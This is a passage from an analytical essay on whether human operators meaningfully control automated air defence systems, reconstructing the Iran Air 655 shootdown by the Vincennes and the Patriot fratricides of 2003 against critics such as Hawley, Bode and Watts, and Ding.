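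A list of permitted targets has the same immediate effect whether engineers write it into software or a general writes it into an order. If a system's role stays fixed for years and every crew obeys it, both explanations for the limited damage predict the same record, and no shootdown could show which is correct.

Restricted authority differs from narrow capability because a commander can change it with an order. A message can give Patriot a role against aircraft, and the battery can take it up with its existing hardware and software, but no order can extend the range of a Tor-M1. Directive 3000.09 also treats missions as changeable. If the services modify an approved autonomous weapon and its intended missions or targets become substantially different, it needs a new senior review, which the deputy defence secretary can waive in urgent cases. Aguirre defines narrowness partly by the tasks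 for which developers built a system. Patriot's developers built it to hit aircraft as well as missiles, so an order not to hit aircraft doesn't make it narrower.

Some limits are harder to classify as limits on authority or on function. Aegis crews write doctrine statements that the computer applies, while C-RAM generates its no-fire sectors automatically. A workable test is to count a limit as one on authority if the crew or its commanders can remove it while the system is in use, as they can with the Aegis statements, and as one on function if removing it would take a redesign.

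Requiring higher approval or a human decision to fire doesn't narrow the function in either sense. A battery that needs a colonel's consent for every shot can still engage the same targets.

The restraints also fail in different ways. A Tor-M1's range still limits it when the radio goes dead, but a role order works only if the crew receives it, understands it and applies it to a correctly labelled track. If the label is wrong, a person who looks at the track and doubts the label can still save the aircraft.

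## The view that human control was largely nominal

Some critics doubt that operators can often prevent a mistaken shootdown. An operator who has seconds to decide, sees only what the computer displays and has learned to trust it will probably approve almost anything it proposes. The crew's control is then nominal, because the computer in effect selects the target. If the critics are right, something other than the operators must have limited each mistake to one aircraft.

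The criticism is easiest to accept for automatic mode, where the operator only watches, but it also applies when a person has to approve every shot, because approval can become a habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) gives the example of a radiotherapy machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages and resumed when the operator pressed "P" to proceed. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, and one unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

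### Why people monitor machines badly

Hawley was more optimistic about automation when he began working on Patriot. By 1992 he had read the research on how people work with automated systems, and he wrote a paper to support his case for caution about automatic mode, which the Army had used in the 1991 Gulf War. He couldn't persuade the Army's system and training developers. After the shootdowns of 2003 he gave the same paper to the Army's investigators, and one told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

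His argument begins with the operator's attention. The commanding general at Fort Bliss, then the home of the Army's air defence school, described the operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, an operator who has been watching the machine rather than controlling it must first work out what is happening in the sky and only then judge whether to step in. By then the missile may already have been launched.

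Operators get worse at supervising a machine when it is reliable. After a long run of correct results, they stop making checks they would otherwise make. They also get less practice at doing the job themselves, so their skills fade, as has happened to pilots who rely heavily on automated flight controls. Simulators help only in part, because it is hard to train people for extreme situations, which are when they need to intervene.

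Hawley thinks that more automated systems often need operators with more expertise, though many people assume the opposite, because an operator can't tell when the software is wrong without knowing how it reaches its results. After 1991 the Army nevertheless gave Patriot crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The remaining training was mostly rote drills, which prepared crews to pass certification and join the duty rota, but not to question the system's classification of a target.

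He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. American rules have long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but nobody has clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

Hawley borrows a term for this predicament, the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. Operators stay in practice under manual control, and a fully reliable machine wouldn't need their help. Patriot lies in between, reliable enough for its operators to stop doubting it but not reliable enough to run unsupervised. Making it more reliable may not solve the problem. A crew would check every label if one in ten were wrong, but if only one in ten thousand were wrong, many operators would never have seen an error before facing one with serious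 consequences.

He therefore regards mistakes like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains the idea through two features of hazardous systems. They are complex, so their parts interact in ways operators can't foresee, and tightly coupled, so a small fault spreads before anyone can contain it. Tight coupling calls for central authority because there is no time to improvise, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. No organisation can fully satisfy both demands, so some accidents are unavoidable even if everyone is competent. "Normal" here means built into the system, and such accidents can still be rare.

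This explains why operators miss errors, but not why the damage stayed small. Hawley himself says that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of error people will make, but very weak at predicting when errors will happen and how many there will be.

### A lower standard of control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Bode and Watts extend the criticism from Patriot to air defence in general. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and studied five shootdowns in detail. These were the four core cases listed earlier and Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Russian-made Buk missile system destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people.

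They grade human control on a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. People deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. People choose from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. The program selects the target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. The program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. The program selects the target and attacks with nobody involved.

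Patriot's semi-automatic mode looks like the third level and its automatic mode like the fourth. Bode and Watts argue that the two can amount to the same thing in practice, because a person who must approve a shot at machine speed can do little more than object or fail to object. Several short-range systems in their catalogue, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds to detect and engage a target in automatic mode.

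They describe the operator's job as both minimal and "impossibly complex". The computer does most of the work, but the operator has to notice within seconds, under stress, when it has made a mistake, and Patriot's air battle software alone runs to more than 3.5 million lines of code. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and can scrutinise the machine's choice. To do that, they also need information from outside the system to check the screen against.

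At least 89 states operate air defence systems. Bode and Watts's most ambitious claim is that decades of buying and using these systems have led armed forces to accept a small role for the operator, without anyone openly debating it. They call this a norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate. A treaty requiring human control could then end up approving the limited control that Patriot crews had in 2003.

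There is some support for this. The United States cited the long use of Aegis and Patriot as a precedent for autonomous weapons in its 2024 submission to the UN. But relying on a precedent is different from lowering a standard, and the Air Force tightened its control over Patriot after the shootdowns of 2003. Bode and Watts also acknowledge that open sources seldom reveal the rules of engagement under which crews use these systems, and a system that can fire by itself may be kept for years in a mode that doesn't allow it.

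The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because five failures can't show how often human control works, though they can show how it breaks down. Bode explains in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* that crises such as fratricides often made people more willing to talk and produced more reports on how the systems worked.

The five cases don't all show the same breakdown. Bode and Watts could not establish how much control people had over the Buk, or which mode the Tor-M1 was in. On the Vincennes, the computer had the airliner's height right, but the crew got it wrong. A crew that overrides good data is making a real decision, however bad, so its control isn't nominal. Bode and Watts would reply that automation still shaped the mistake, through the speed of events and the way the system presented its data. That is plausible, but it still means that people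 made the decision, even if they made it badly.

Bode and Watts, in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, later asked a similar question about weapons that circle an area before diving at a target. Bode's recent work is more practical. Nadibaidze and Bode (2026), in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, set out best practices for the policymakers, developers and users of military AI. At UN discussions in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) called human agency an under-recognised part of human judgment and control. Such advice only makes sense if better practice can give operators back some control, so even a leading critic doesn't treat its loss as inevitable.

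### Mistakes made years before the shot

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks investigators look for the causes of military accidents too late in the sequence of events. They study the crew's last few minutes before the accident, but the decisions that left the crew with few good options may have been made when the software was designed.

The US military has usually bought software by the waterfall model. Officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and testing comes near the end. By the time operators see the product, changing it is slow and expensive. According to Ding, this makes accidents more likely in three ways: the controls confuse people, developers miss dangers that users would have spotted, and known faults stay in place because nobody wants to reopen the design. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive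 that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding used process tracing, which means reconstructing the chain of events behind a case and checking each link against what rival theories predict. A surprising interaction between parts would support one rival, normal accident theory. The other rival holds that "high reliability organisations", such as the crews of nuclear submarines, can run dangerous technology safely through experience and a habit of learning from failure. An undertrained crew would support that theory. A fault that developers knew about, and that training could not have fixed, would support Ding's own view. He drew on declassified documents, archived discussions among computer specialists, and interviews with contractors and military officials. He deliberately chose accidents that other scholars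 had used to illustrate the rival theories.

He traces the Vincennes crew's trouble to the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully for the Aegis display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe recalled that the Navy's review of the written requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. Later tests were easy because crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation never mentions RCA, though it refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times.

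Ding points out that the military knew about Patriot's main weaknesses before the war. Besides the IFF problem, operational testing had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet the Army neither fixed that fault nor taught crews about it. He accepts that the F/A-18 loss, which began with a false track produced by radar interference, fits normal accident theory better. After the war, the Army Research Laboratory set up a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to study how alert the operators were, but its researchers warned against blaming the operators too much and pointed to flaws in the original concept.

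The history is persuasive about where particular faults came from, but it is weaker as proof that the waterfall model caused the accidents, because Ding has no air defence system built another way to compare with Aegis and Patriot. He contrasts them instead with the software the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with users and repaired an outage within 12 hours. But a scheduling program doesn't have to identify aircraft that may be about to attack, and he concedes that one mission is a short record.

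### Can operators regain control?

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, since even experienced crews would have had very little time or information to decide whether to overrule the computer. He argues that more capable operators can't compensate for a display that omits information they need.

Hawley reports that the Army added oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system is sometimes wrong. Trainees now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the computer about a classification. He considers this a partial repair, because training had not become much longer by 2017 and soldiers still moved on before they were truly proficient. Similar mistakes also still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. After the loss of flight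 655, the Navy paid for seven years of research that led to changes in the Aegis interface, according to Bode and Watts.

Human control is at least partly real if doctrine and training change how crews behave, and some evidence suggests that they do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technologies differently and can reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, although mishaps remain possible.

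Others accept that human control is sometimes nominal and don't object. Hawley himself supports highly automated fire against a saturation attack by ballistic missiles, because operators who trust the system too little could hold its fire and let missiles through. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* goes further, arguing that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse, for example in ship self-defence. The case for nominal control is much weaker when airliners are in range.

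### What to expect if control was nominal

If this view is right, a human operator should make little difference to what a battery destroys. Suppose a computer wrongly labels 100 friendly aircraft as missiles. Operators who catch 80 of the errors would approve 20 shots, while operators who catch five would approve 95, almost as many as the machine would fire on its own. Critics of human control expect the real number caught to be close to five, at least for ordinary crews with the usual time to decide.

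On this view, a crew that trusted one wrong label would also trust the next, so the battery would stop firing only when it ran out of targets or missiles, or when someone outside it intervened. Orders from above could therefore have limited the damage even if the operators did not.

In Hawley's version of the argument, crews can make more difference. He would expect expert crews, given time to think, to catch errors that novices miss, so results should vary with training and time even if having a human present changes nothing by itself. Ding would expect the same fault to defeat good and bad crews alike until someone rewrites the software.

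Records of operators refusing to fire would count against the view that human control was largely nominal. So would a case in which a crew fired even though the system's data indicated a harmless aircraft, because the crew would then have made the fatal choice.

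## Iran Air 655: would the machine have spared the airliner?

The crew of the Vincennes fired on an aircraft that their computer was tracking correctly. On 3 July 1988, Iran Air flight 655 was climbing out of Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that civil and military aircraft share, on its way to Dubai. People in the ship's control room reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain launched two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. The correct tracking does not establish that the computer, operating without the crew, would have spared the airliner.

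The fullest account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared what the crew remembered with tapes from the ship's computers, which had recorded the radar tracks and many of the operators' button presses second by second. As the report went up to the defence secretary, General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added comments called endorsements, which didn't always agree with each other.

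### Seven minutes

American warships were in the Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked the American frigate Stark by mistake, and commanders then told captains that they need not wait to be fired on before responding. In late June 1988 Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. The F-14 was mainly a threat to other aircraft. In *The Fog of War* (2018), Cox, then director of the US Navy's history office, wrote that the Americans had no intelligence that Iran had fitted its F-14s with anti-ship missiles, but thought it possible.

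On the morning of 3 July an Iranian gunboat fired at or near the Vincennes's helicopter. The Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule. It headed towards the fight, and the control tower didn't warn the pilot.

The tapes show an ordinary climb. Distances are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

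| Iranian time | Distance from ship | Recorded height (feet) | On the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles | 4,000 | The first radio warning goes out |
| 10:20 | 34 miles | 6,160 | The crew see a military IFF reading and label the track an F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles | 7,000 | An officer tells headquarters that the ship intends to fire at 20 miles |
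| 10:22 | 20 miles | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 14 miles | 12,000 | An operator starts reporting a descent |
| 10:24 | 10 miles | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 10:24 | 8 miles | 13,500 | The missiles hit the airliner |

An operator first labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" within a minute of take-off, because standing guidance for American ships in the Gulf was to give every track from Iran that label, whatever the aircraft was doing. The identification supervisor then looked for it in a timetable of airline flights. Flight 655 was listed, but it should have left almost half an hour earlier, and he decided that this wasn't it. Cox also blames the darkness of the control room and the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

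The F-14 label came from a single IFF reading. At 10:20 the supervisor saw a reply in Mode II, the military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 had no Mode II transponder. The reply appeared on a separate display, whose equipment picks up replies from a distance the operator sets, and that setting doesn't follow a moving aircraft. The supervisor had selected the airliner while it was over the runway and left the setting there for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried it to the ship.

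The main Aegis computer, which matches each reply to a track, recorded only the airliner's correct Mode III code from take-off to impact. But Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the code didn't prove the aircraft was harmless.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens. One officer noticed the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard, and nobody else in the room disputed the label.

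Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

At 10:21 Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, heard from his air defence adviser that the Vincennes would fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the identification, and his approval added little protection beyond the instruction to warn. Rogers could also have fired without Less's approval, because the rules let a captain act in self-defence when there was no time to consult a superior.

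The captain had permission to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he waited because it was giving off no radar signals that would confirm it as a fighter. The Vincennes kept transmitting warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, and nobody answered. The warnings gave a course, speed and height but didn't clearly identify the aircraft they were meant for. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening to the international distress frequency because he was busy with the climb and with air traffic control.

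When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the senior officers, began reporting that it was descending. By the end he was shouting. The ship's missiles would be less effective inside 10 miles, and an aircraft carrying Maverick missiles could already have been close enough to use them. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, and the missiles left the ship 17 seconds later.

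### What the screens showed

Rogers and his advisers sat facing four large screens, each 42 inches square. A track appeared as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction, and operators could add a short tag. The screens couldn't show a track's current height. An officer had to read the height on the small text display at his own console, and read it again later to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Ding attributes the crew's trouble partly to this design.

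The ship's displays showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but the air defence adviser told Rogers, as a fact, that it was descending. Crist criticised him for not first glancing at the display directly in front of him. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers also routinely relied on his operators, who he said were better trained to read the displays. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, who should have checked the reports, was inexperienced and hadn't finished qualifying for the post.

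The screens also made it harder to recognise an ordinary flight. The airway to Dubai was 20 miles wide at that point, but the screen showed it as a single line. Flight 655 was a little over three miles from the centre, well inside the airway. Rogers had seen airliners keep to the middle, so he treated the distance as evidence that this was not one. The radar operators could not tell a large airliner from a small fighter by its echo.

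### Two explanations for the false descent

Fogarty couldn't reconcile the reports of a descent with the tapes, so he asked the Navy for medical advice, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They attributed the reports to "scenario fulfillment", or unconsciously distorting new information to fit a story one already believes. The coordinator was convinced that he was watching an F-14 that ignored warnings and flew straight at the ship. He expected an attacking aircraft to descend next, so he perceived a descent.

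Fogarty also suggested simpler mistakes. The coordinator may have called out distances, which really were falling, and his listeners may have taken them for heights. Or he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. Fogarty traced one false memory to a real reading. An air controller remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet, a height it passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

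Rogers had another explanation, which Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, tested in a thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. Roberts and Dotterway, in *The Vincennes incident*, later developed it further. They think the crew may have read the data of a different aircraft, in the following way:

1. The Vincennes gave the airliner the track number 4474, and the frigate Sides, which shared data with it, gave the same aircraft the number 4131.
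2. Aegis matched the two tracks and kept 4131. It didn't alert the operators to the change.
3. An American destroyer in the Gulf of Oman happened to give the unused number, 4474, to a US Navy A-6 attack jet that was descending more than 100 miles away.
4. A British warship joined the data link and passed the A-6's track to the Vincennes.
5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the old number and read out the A-6's speed and falling height.

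The tapes support part of this. They show a second aircraft numbered 4474 in the ship's system, which someone selected at one console for five seconds at 10:22. It was flying at 448 knots at 11,900 feet. Soon after the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that its target had been doing 445 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385, so the reported speed fits the second aircraft, an A-6, much better.

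Dotterway also collected the heights that crew members remembered. She selected the memories that differed most from the tapes, from eight people, and found that they fell along a fairly neat descending line. This is weaker evidence than the speed, because leaving out the memories that agree with a climb is likely to make the rest look like a descent. Crowe noted that the witnesses who supported the coordinator might not have reached their view independently. Rogers also had an obvious interest in the result, and the tapes can't confirm his question or the answer, because nobody could recover the console actions at his position or his advisers'.

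Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the narrow ground that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131, but the rival explanation concerns a different number, 4474.

The timing is a better objection. On Fogarty's timeline, the A-6's track dropped out of the ship's system about 40 seconds after the operator selected it, and no later than about 10:23:45. The coordinator began reporting a descent around then and repeated it over the next few miles, by which time he could hardly have been reading the A-6's height. However, other crew members remembered signs of a descent when the airliner was still 20 to 25 miles away, and the A-6 could explain those. Perhaps a reading from the wrong aircraft led the crew to believe the airliner was descending, and their expectations sustained that belief. Cox accepts the track number explanation without this qualification.

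If the track numbers did mislead the crew, Aegis was more to blame than Fogarty concluded, because it changed the number of a suspected attacker without alerting anyone. But the change wouldn't necessarily have mattered if Aegis had been firing automatically. Dotterway explains that the system also keeps a hidden internal number for each track, and the airliner's stayed the same from detection to impact, so the computer itself didn't confuse the two aircraft.

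### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, also tracked flight 655 and saw it climb with a Mode III code. Their captain, Commander David Carlson, had heard the F-14 report and had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft, which continued on its course. A fighter pilot with a warning receiver might have reacted, but airliners don't normally carry one.

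Carlson decided that the aircraft was no threat. According to Fogarty, his reasons were the distance at which it would pass the Sides, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals and past experience. Two of Carlson's crew said they had identified it as a regular airline flight and told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing this. An observer recalled people in the control room yelling about a commercial aircraft.

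Cox goes further than Fogarty and writes that Carlson concluded the aircraft was an airliner. Cox says Carlson kept this to himself because he assumed the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. His silence removed what may have been the best chance for someone outside the Vincennes to correct the mistake.

The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the Sides wasn't fighting gunboats and the aircraft wasn't flying straight at it. Still, people with less advanced equipment judged the aircraft correctly from much the same data, so having a person make the decision didn't make the mistake on the Vincennes inevitable.

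### Would an automatic rule have fired?

The best evidence in Aegis's defence is Fogarty's judgment that the system worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in its computer. The computer showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside an airway, at an airliner's speed, with a civil code.

But Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner. Crowe pointed out that it was not designed to identify aircraft types, which was "still a matter for human judgment". He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, because without it the track would still have been an assumed enemy flying at the ship, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

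Aegis's actions without human input would therefore have depended on its doctrine statements, the if-then rules that its crew had written. The fuller public version of the Department of Defense report lists those in force that morning, although censors removed the first item and some of the numbers. One statement had the computer query tracks by IFF every minute. Another had it label certain unidentified aircraft as assumed enemies, but only at heights of at least 55,000 feet and speeds of at least 1,150 knots. Flight 655 was far below both minimums, so the computer would not have labelled it hostile under that rule. A person following orders gave it the hostile label.

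A third group of statements was supposed to alert the crew to approaching aircraft, including any inbound track between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 flew through that band towards the ship, yet Fogarty found that no track had set off an alert during the engagement. He gave no reason in the published findings. The missing alert is a reason not to be too confident about how any rule would have worked that day.

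Because of the censored item, outsiders can't tell whether the crew had a rule for launching missiles automatically, but the missiles fired at the airliner weren't launched that way. Rogers turned a key, and other people then had to select the weapon, assign a radar to guide it and authorise the shot. One operator lost time pressing the button for a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system accepted the request, because a colleague hadn't completed an earlier step. The ship also had two automatic guns for close defence, but one was out of order and the other, though in automatic mode, was under a "hold fire" order.

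The answer therefore depends on what firing rule we invent for the computer. Suppose it fires at any track that is labelled "assumed enemy", flies towards the ship, gives no friendly IFF reply and comes within 20 miles. Flight 655 had that label from its first minute and was flying towards the ship, and no airliner can give the encrypted reply that identifies a friendly military aircraft. The computer would have fired at 20 miles instead of 10, which at about 380 knots is roughly a minute and a half sooner.

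If the computer's firing rule also required the aircraft to be descending, or to lack a civil code, it would not have fired given the same accurate data, and everyone on board would have lived.

American commanders in 1988 had reasons to dislike the second rule, under which a computer would spare every aircraft that climbed and gave a civil code. Their guidance was that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until the last moment. Iranian military aircraft had used civil codes and sometimes followed airline routes. Crowe argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack the ship.

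The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. The first rule's label applied to everything from Iran, so it didn't count as positive identification. The rules of engagement left commanders to judge intent by weighing warnings, silence and behaviour. The first rule would also have threatened many other flights. Flight 655 ran twice a week, and more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf every week. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners. Crews seem to have told civil and military traffic apart fairly well most of the time.

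The accurate sensors would have saved flight 655 only if somebody had already decided that a climb or a civil code was a reason not to fire. An automatic system designed around that summer's fears would more likely have relied on the label, course and distance, and shot the airliner down sooner. Rogers's decision to wait at 20 miles was better because it left time for someone to correct the label, although he instead received false reports that the aircraft was descending.

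The delay also suggests that human control was more than nominal, although Rogers was acting on bad information relayed by others.

### Critics of the official account

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that no American had been negligent. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran, for starting the gunboat fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Crist proposed an administrative censure, but Crowe advised against it and the defence secretary withdrew it, according to the version of the report that the Department of Defense first released. Rogers received a medal, the Legion of Merit, at the end of his tour.

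Many of the critics begin by asking why the ship was there at all. Cox writes that Rogers had repeatedly asked for a more active role and that his ship had a reputation as a "robo-cruiser". That morning he took it about 50 miles from its assigned station. A superior countermanded the move, but Rogers turned back towards the boats when his helicopter reported coming under fire. Cox thinks those shots were probably a warning. The boats weren't attacking merchant ships at the time, and the Vincennes violated standing orders by entering Iranian waters to pursue them. Less gave permission to fire on the boats without knowing this.

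Fogarty recorded that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters but found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. The rules allowed a ship to pursue an attacker into territorial waters if the attacker remained an imminent threat. The public didn't learn the ship's position at first, because censors removed it from the 1988 release. Crowe had told reporters that the ship was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. The crew had made the same claim in their radio warnings to the airliner.

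Fogarty treated the gun battle as a burden on Captain Rogers, but it was also a result of Rogers's own decisions. Some Navy officers, including captains of other ships nearby, believed that his aggressiveness had got him into trouble. If they were right, he was partly responsible for the haste in the control room. The crew reported an F-14 both before and after the launch, which is strong evidence against the belief, held by many Iranians, that he shot down the airliner on purpose.

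The crew's errors also reached the public as fact. Crowe first said the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its air corridor, and that electronic signals had marked it as an F-14. Fogarty contradicted him on each point, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that August. The dive and speed Crowe described match the report the Vincennes sent after the shootdown, which gave the speed as 445 knots, or about 512 miles per hour.

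### What the Navy changed

Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing height on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF setting follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire. The Navy later changed the Aegis interface, as Bode and Watts report, but mistaken shootdowns remained possible. Another Aegis cruiser shot down a US Navy jet by mistake in 2024.

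Fogarty advised against changing the rules of engagement, but Crist promised to correct the guidance that had labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy. A crew would still have many other reasons for suspicion, but if a computer fired on the basis of that label, the correction could determine whether it targeted an airliner from Bandar Abbas.

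## Patriot in 2003: was anyone deciding to fire?

The crew of the Vincennes got the airliner's height wrong even though the ship's computer had it right. In the 2003 Iraq war, the first error came from the computers. A Patriot computer labelled a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and, ten days later, others showed a ballistic missile where there was only an American F/A-18. Patriot missiles destroyed both jets and killed three airmen. Between the two losses, another Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot attacked the battery.

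Mislabelling an aircraft kills people only if a battery then fires at it. The mode the batteries were in determined how much a person had to do with the launch, and the Army had not originally meant crews to use that mode.

### From Safeguard to Patriot

An engineer at the main contractor for Patriot once told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles. The United States deployed Safeguard briefly in the 1970s, then gave it up under an arms treaty with the Soviet Union.

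People were needed mainly to authorise Safeguard to start, after which the computer ran the battle. This made sense because Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where no friendly aircraft fly, and a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly jets and helicopters, so it has far more chances to misidentify something.

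When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley says the designers included the mode because the Safeguard logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. Patriot was then a weapon against aircraft, but from 1988 the Army gave it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds because semi-automatic mode was too slow. Hawley heard stories of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no crew hit one.

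The Army left that war very confident in Patriot. President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, the manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that the true figure was no more than four out of 47. If the panel was right, the Army's faith in automatic mode rested on a greatly overstated success rate.

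Over the next 12 years the Army trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking aircraft faded, as the Army later admitted in a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. Patriot units targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and again in April 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. These warnings involved only simulated shots, so nobody was hurt and the fault remained.

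### False missiles in Kuwait

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the closest view of the crews before the invasion. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait and saw missiles that did not exist appear on its screens. Once, a Raytheon employee threw open the door of the operations centre and yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

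Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such false tracks before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer couldn't make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews couldn't practise telling them from real ones. A Patriot battery in Jordan had already had the same trouble, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, as an internal Army report later acknowledged.

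So at least one battalion knew that a missile symbol might be a false track. But its officers were expecting missiles with chemical warheads, and a crew that dismissed a real missile as false could have got thousands of soldiers killed.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings on the shootdown. Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at about 2.45 a.m. on 23 March. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the jet at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard instantly.

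The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but it could fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence. The Board found that the crew had followed the rules. It named eight contributory factors, most of them on the American side.

One was the definition of an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's computer. Programmers had made it broad enough to cover many missiles from around the world, and a jet descending towards its base also fit it. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

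The crew also had very little to check the label against. McCarthy (2013) reanalysed the case in an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method for finding missing safeguards throughout an organisation. He concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, the encrypted Mode IV query. That source failed because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit instruments did not show. According to the Board, a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

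The battery should also have been able to query Mode I, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes, which the Board counted as a factor. But the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in Mode I, and a failed power supply might have disabled its transponder altogether.

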